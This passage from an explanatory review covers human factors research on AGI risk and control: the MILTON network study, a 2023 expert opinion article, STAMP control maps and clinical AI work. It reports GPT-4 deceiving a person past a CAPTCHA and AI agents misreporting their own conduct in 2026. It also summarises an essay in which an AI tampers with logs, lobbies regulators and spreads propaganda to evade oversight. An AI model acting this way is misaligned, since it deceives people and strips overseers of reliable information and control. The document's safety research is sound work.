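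Some of the conclusions depend on which description is right. The authors reported a network density of 0.51 and called the network highly connected, comparing it with densities of 0.20 to 0.26 for darknet markets in an earlier EAST study. With 64 links, the density would be only 0.06. The idea that MILTON could reach pedestrians and cyclists through social media also depends on links between social media and those road users. The risk that controllers don't receive MILTON's plans is unaffected, because it depends only on the link between MILTON and its controllers.

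EAST-BL breaks the links one at a time, so it does not show what happens when several fail together, although the group's own account of accidents suggests that failures would combine. The study also left out cyberattacks and the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, and recommended separate research on them. This is a large omission because MILTON depends on apps, social media and connected cars.

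Another gap is that the study considers what happens when information fails to arrive, but not what happens when the information that arrives is false. McLean and colleagues mention a real example of such deception, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a person to help it past a CAPTCHA, a security check, by claiming to be a human with a vision impairment. The forecast that an AGI might leave its controllers uninformed looks apt given that AI agents misreported their own conduct in 2026, but those agents sent false reports rather than none. To cover such cases, an analyst would have to go through the same links again and ask, for each one, how the receiver could tell that the information was false.

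## Read's own position and the case for controls across the whole system (2023 to 2026)

Read wrote the forecasts with seven colleagues, so they do not show which views are her own. The clearest record of her views is a 2023 article in which ten HFE researchers, including Read, Salmon and McLean, answered three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which HFE concepts matter most in developing it, and how the discipline can help to make it safe, ethical and usable. Each researcher had a guideline of 500 words in total for the three answers and could make only minor changes, such as correcting typing errors, once Salmon had compiled them. The answers are opinions, and because the researchers wrote independently, none replies directly to another.

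### The futures Read fears

Read considered the most critical risks to be existential. An AGI trying to solve climate change, armed conflict or food insecurity might conclude, "probably correctly" in her view, that humans are the problem, and then remove them or greatly reduce their numbers. If the AGI is right about the cause, protection would have to come from limits on what it is willing or able to do, because giving it better information would not protect anyone.

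Her other fear is of an AGI that looks after people too well. Nobody would have to work or solve difficult problems, which Read acknowledged would be good for the many people whose work or living conditions are now poor or dangerous. But she asked whether people would still learn and improve without challenges, whether a life of recreation would have any purpose, and how losing self-determination would affect wellbeing. The combat aircraft studies listed a similar risk, enfeeblement, but Read was thinking of the whole species. An accident-reporting system would probably miss this kind of harm, since there would be no accident to report and most people might be content.

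### Regulation that changes with the technology

Read expected superintelligent AGI to make much of her discipline's traditional work redundant. People would probably be unable to monitor and control such a system through screens and alarms designed by human developers, and the AGI would probably design any interface itself. She thought workload, usability and one person's awareness of a situation might still deserve some attention, but that concepts dealing with whole systems would matter more. The article's summary table lists all three among her chosen concepts without showing how much she doubted them.

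She proposed two replacements. One is joint optimisation, which means designing the social and technical parts of a system together instead of finishing the machine and then fitting people around it. Read applied the idea to government as well as workplaces. She argued that regulators and other public institutions should evolve alongside AGI, because forcing it into old arrangements would not work. In practice, a regulator might develop a way to inspect a new AGI ability while developers are still working on that ability. She did not say how to make institutions change that fast.

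Distributed cognition is thinking spread across people and tools. A ship's navigators, for example, work out their position together using charts and instruments. Read expected AGI to link people and machines in this way over great distances, perhaps through brain-computer interfaces. A safety analyst would then have to study the whole group, not just an operator at a screen. Read admitted that this was difficult to conceptualise, and she suggested a direction for research but did not give a procedure.

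On the third question, she wrote that HFE methods can identify what might go wrong, but that recommendations are best developed with the people who will implement them. She wanted computer scientists, ethicists, lawyers and regulators involved in the design process immediately. Her centre already works this way outside AI. UniSC's *2024 Research update* describes PreventiMap, a method in which researchers map the causes of a safety problem and then design remedies with the industry concerned. One PreventiMap project, with the regulator WorkSafe Victoria, led to a programme that trained nearly 200 frontline leaders to prevent violence at work.

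The MILTON researchers did not follow this advice and consulted nobody outside their team. Following it for AGI also poses a problem, because developers would have to implement many of the controls. Tony Carden, another of the ten, pointed out that developers already lead most efforts to control AI risk and stand to profit from AI. They know best which controls are workable, but they have a reason to prefer weak ones.

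### Her co-authors' objections

Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University rejected the premise of the questions. She does not believe AGI is possible, and she argued that researchers should build narrow AI that does dull, dirty or dangerous work or complements human abilities. Even a true AGI, she wrote, would pose risks no different from those of guns, planes or social media, which people can use for good or evil. Read assumed a system that people could not directly control, so she and Cooke disagree about what AGI would be like, before any question of how to control it. Single AI models now do many kinds of work, which makes Cooke's future of narrow AI look less likely than it did in 2023. The article's summary reports a "clear consensus" that AGI could pose a significant threat, which does not fit Cooke's answer well.

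Missy Cummings of George Mason University was more worried by people who think AGI has already arrived. She described Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car has driven itself well for a few miles, and she expected that somebody would eventually die after following a chatbot's medical advice. Read did not discuss overtrust in her answers, but it comes up in her road research. She and her colleagues found that Australian driver licensing did not account for automated vehicles, and they wanted users to learn what the vehicles cannot do.

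Peter Hancock thought HFE would have a "little-felt influence" on AGI, however sensible its advice. In his view, companies adopt human-centred design when it helps them make money and drop it when it seems to threaten their returns, while professional standards take too long to write. Read partly conceded this, naming time and the ability of HFE specialists to influence development and regulation as the key challenges. She proposed engaging policymakers and developers early, but that would not give the discipline power to make a company follow advice that would lose it money. Legislators have that power, but in Rasmussen's account law changes more slowly than technology or management.

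Chris Baber objected to aligning an AGI's values with human ones because he does not think anyone can reduce human values to quantities for a machine to maximise. Read was more hopeful and suggested that alignment could draw on the values of sociotechnical theory, such as treating people as assets, treating technology as a tool to assist them and promoting quality of life. These values avoid part of Baber's objection because they are principles rather than scores, but somebody would still have to turn "quality of life" into something an AGI could act on.

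McLean's doubts were about HFE's methods, most of which produce a static picture and take a long time to apply. An AGI might learn and improve itself quickly, so he wanted the discipline to use more computer simulation. He also suspected that hierarchical models such as STAMP would not suit future systems, which would probably be organised as networks. Read was more confident and wrote that the discipline already had a range of methods for identifying AGI's risks. McLean's doubt about hierarchical models is awkward for both of them, because they published a STAMP study together that same year.

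### Mapping AI governance level by level

In a February 2025 article on UniSC's website, *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, Salmon argued for controls across the whole system. He wrote that regulation is only one part of the network of controls that AI needs, which also includes standards, training, security measures and incident reporting. He also wanted controls on the interactions between AI systems, people and organisations, as well as on the AI itself. He did not say who should operate each control or how they would know whether it was working.

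Rasmussen's levels provide a way to answer both questions, but neither Salmon nor Read appears to have published a map of AI governance as a whole. The closest is the STAMP study Read led, *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (Read, McLean and colleagues, 2023). It modelled how Australia controls new road technologies, with highly automated vehicles and AI cameras that detect drivers' phone use as examples. STAMP divides the levels into two parallel hierarchies, one for designing and building a technology and one for operating it. This suits AI because the company that develops a system is often not the organisation that uses it.

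One control that Read and colleagues found missing was a process requiring manufacturers to tell governments, retailers or consumers about known weaknesses, such as a vehicle vision system that testing has shown to be less reliable in certain weather. They suggested making manufacturers share such limitations openly. Governments could then put up signs where the technology is known to be unreliable, and retailers could brief new owners.

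The same control could apply to other kinds of AI. The table shows how it would work at each of Rasmussen's levels for an imagined hospital tool that recommends drug doses and is less reliable for very old patients. The example is inferred from the team's road research and does not come from any of their papers.

| Level | What it passes down | What it receives from below |
|---|---|---|
| Government | A law that developers must disclose known weaknesses | Reviews of whether disclosure reduces harm |
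| Regulator | Rules on what to test and whom to tell | Developers' disclosures and hospitals' incident reports |
| Developer | A warning about very old patients, and a limit built into the tool | Reports of wrong recommendations |
| Hospital management | A rule that a pharmacist must check these doses | Audits of the checks |
| Pharmacists and doctors | A checked or corrected dose | The patient's response |

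This measure uses all three of the project's classes of control, since the law applies to developers, the limit is inside the tool and the pharmacist's check belongs to the wider system. It also shows why each control needs its own feedback. If busy pharmacists began approving doses without looking, the law, the warning and the hospital's rule would all still be in place, and only the audits would reveal the change. A hospital that never audited would report few problems, and the regulator might take the low number as evidence that the warning was working.

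### How the team finds missing controls

Read and colleagues drafted their road model in three two-hour workshops. Ten outside experts from government, universities and industry then reviewed it. The researchers looked for gaps using the experts' comments, their own knowledge of road safety, and a comparison with published models of civil aviation, rail, construction and a military missile simulation.

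They found that road transport had no independent safety regulator, although these are common in other safety-critical industries. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau could investigate accidents in aviation, rail and shipping but not on the roads. The system also lacked feedback, because no agency could systematically track how people changed their behaviour around new technology. Nobody would notice if, for example, cyclists learned that automated vehicles always stop and began pulling out in front of them. A cyclist who then mistook an ordinary car for an automated one could be killed.

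Roads can be unsafe even with a complete set of controls. Read and colleagues cautioned that having many controls does not mean they work, since organisations can have poor information or conflicting goals. They counted 33 actors at a single level on the operations side, including government agencies, courts, universities and industry associations. Each new regulator or investigator would be another body that has to coordinate with the rest.

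In *Towards safer skies*, Jackson, Salmon and Read (2026) designed the control structure that they thought safe drone operations required and had experts review it. They then compared Australia's current system with this proposal and found gaps at every level. A national drone strategy was one of the key controls they recommended. Gaps found this way are only as convincing as the proposed structure, because any control wrongly included in it will appear to be missing from the real system. But drones have already had accidents, and Jackson, with Read as a co-author, had mapped the causes of some of them in *Flying uncharted skies* (2025), whereas a team designing controls for AGI would have no such record.

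Mapping can also show what researchers have not studied. Liddell, McKillop and colleagues (2026) reviewed 84 studies of people who use technology to abuse or control a partner in *Factors That Influence Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Violence*. UniSC's research record lists Liddell as first author and Read as last, while Read's own profile lists Read first. The team sorted the contributing factors into 28 themes and placed them on Rasmussen's levels. Most factors concerned perpetrators, victims, their social surroundings, or devices and software. Few came from higher levels, and most of those were inadequate responses by governments, courts, technology regulators and police.

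The upper levels could be thin because decisions made there matter little, or because few researchers have studied them. A literature review cannot show which explanation is right, and Liddell and colleagues called for research on the whole system. The literature on AGI had a similar gap in 2020, when only two of the 16 papers in the group's review assessed existing rules.

### Trust, teamwork and clinical AI

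Read's most recent AI research is mostly about health. She was the last author of a March 2026 survey led by Jolene Cox, which UniSC summarises on Read's profile. The researchers gave members of the Australian public six imagined scenarios in which AI helped to prevent suicide, some with narrow AI and some with AGI. They asked about five things that might affect acceptance: how well the system would work, how easy it would be to use, what other people would think, whether the necessary support was available, and trust.

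People accepted narrow AI more readily than AGI. Expected performance, social influence and trust all predicted acceptance of narrow AI, but only trust predicted acceptance of AGI. One possible explanation is that people find it hard to judge how well an unfamiliar system would perform, so they rely on a general feeling about it. Cox and her co-authors concluded that people will accept such systems only if they are safe, reliable and trustworthy. The survey measured what people said about hypothetical systems, and acceptance is not evidence of safety. If trust alone decides whether the public accepts an AGI, people could accept an unsafe one because it seems trustworthy, which is close to what worried Cummings.

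Salmon led another 2026 paper, with Read and Cooke among his co-authors, that reviewed how researchers have used the "Big Five" model of teamwork, a widely cited account of what makes teams effective. It covered 38 studies, over half of them in healthcare, and none applied the model to teams that combine people with autonomous machines. This gap supports McLean's doubts about the methods, because teamwork was among the concepts that the ten researchers recommended most often for AGI in 2023.

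A new research centre may help fill this gap. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council is funding a Centre of Research Excellence in Human Factors and AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support, and UniSC dates the grant to 1 November 2025. Read is listed first of its ten investigators. Clinicians already use software to help choose treatments, so the centre's researchers can observe how people work with AI and change any controls that fail, which was impossible with MILTON.

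### Safety engineers outside the group

Other researchers have used the same tools. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to propose a system for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Its four parts are identifying risks, measuring them against set thresholds, reducing them and assigning responsibility for them. The framework would give a company the measurable limits that Read's control maps lack, but it covers mainly developers, with little on the hospitals and road agencies that use AI.

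Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STAMP itself, along with its hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). (Steve Barrett is not the Barrett who co-wrote the fault tree of superintelligence.) An analyst using STPA identifies the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out how each might come about. Barrett and colleagues wrote AI-related prompts for every part of a control loop, including the controller, the sensors and the process under control. They tried them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

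They limited the work to one simple loop in a system already in operation. It does not yet cover several AI agents working together, an AI that improves itself, or a system with no single controller, and they call its use for AGI an open question. The excluded cases are close to the ones that made McLean doubt STAMP.

The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by STAMP's creator, Nancy Leveson, addresses part of his doubt. Its author modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024, starting from one of Leveson's generic control diagrams. The essay argues that AI differs from most hazards because it can act on any of the levels meant to control it. An AI might tamper with the logs that a company relies on, lobby a regulator or spread propaganda to voters. If it takes over the work of human researchers, fewer people are left to blow the whistle.

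An analyst can add these influences to a STAMP diagram, so the hierarchy is still useful for showing who is supposed to control what, though it is less reliable for showing who actually does. The logs example also covers the false reports that the MILTON study left out.

### Whether anyone has tested the controls

The Australian Research Council project set out to design and test controls for AGI, but it appears to have ended without a published test of any. In the MILTON paper, which the project funded, McLean and colleagues left the development of controls to further research. UniSC has since reported that Salmon's AI safety programme produced a framework called SECURE AI, which includes a register of risks and specifies the controls needed to manage them, but UniSC reports no trial of the framework.
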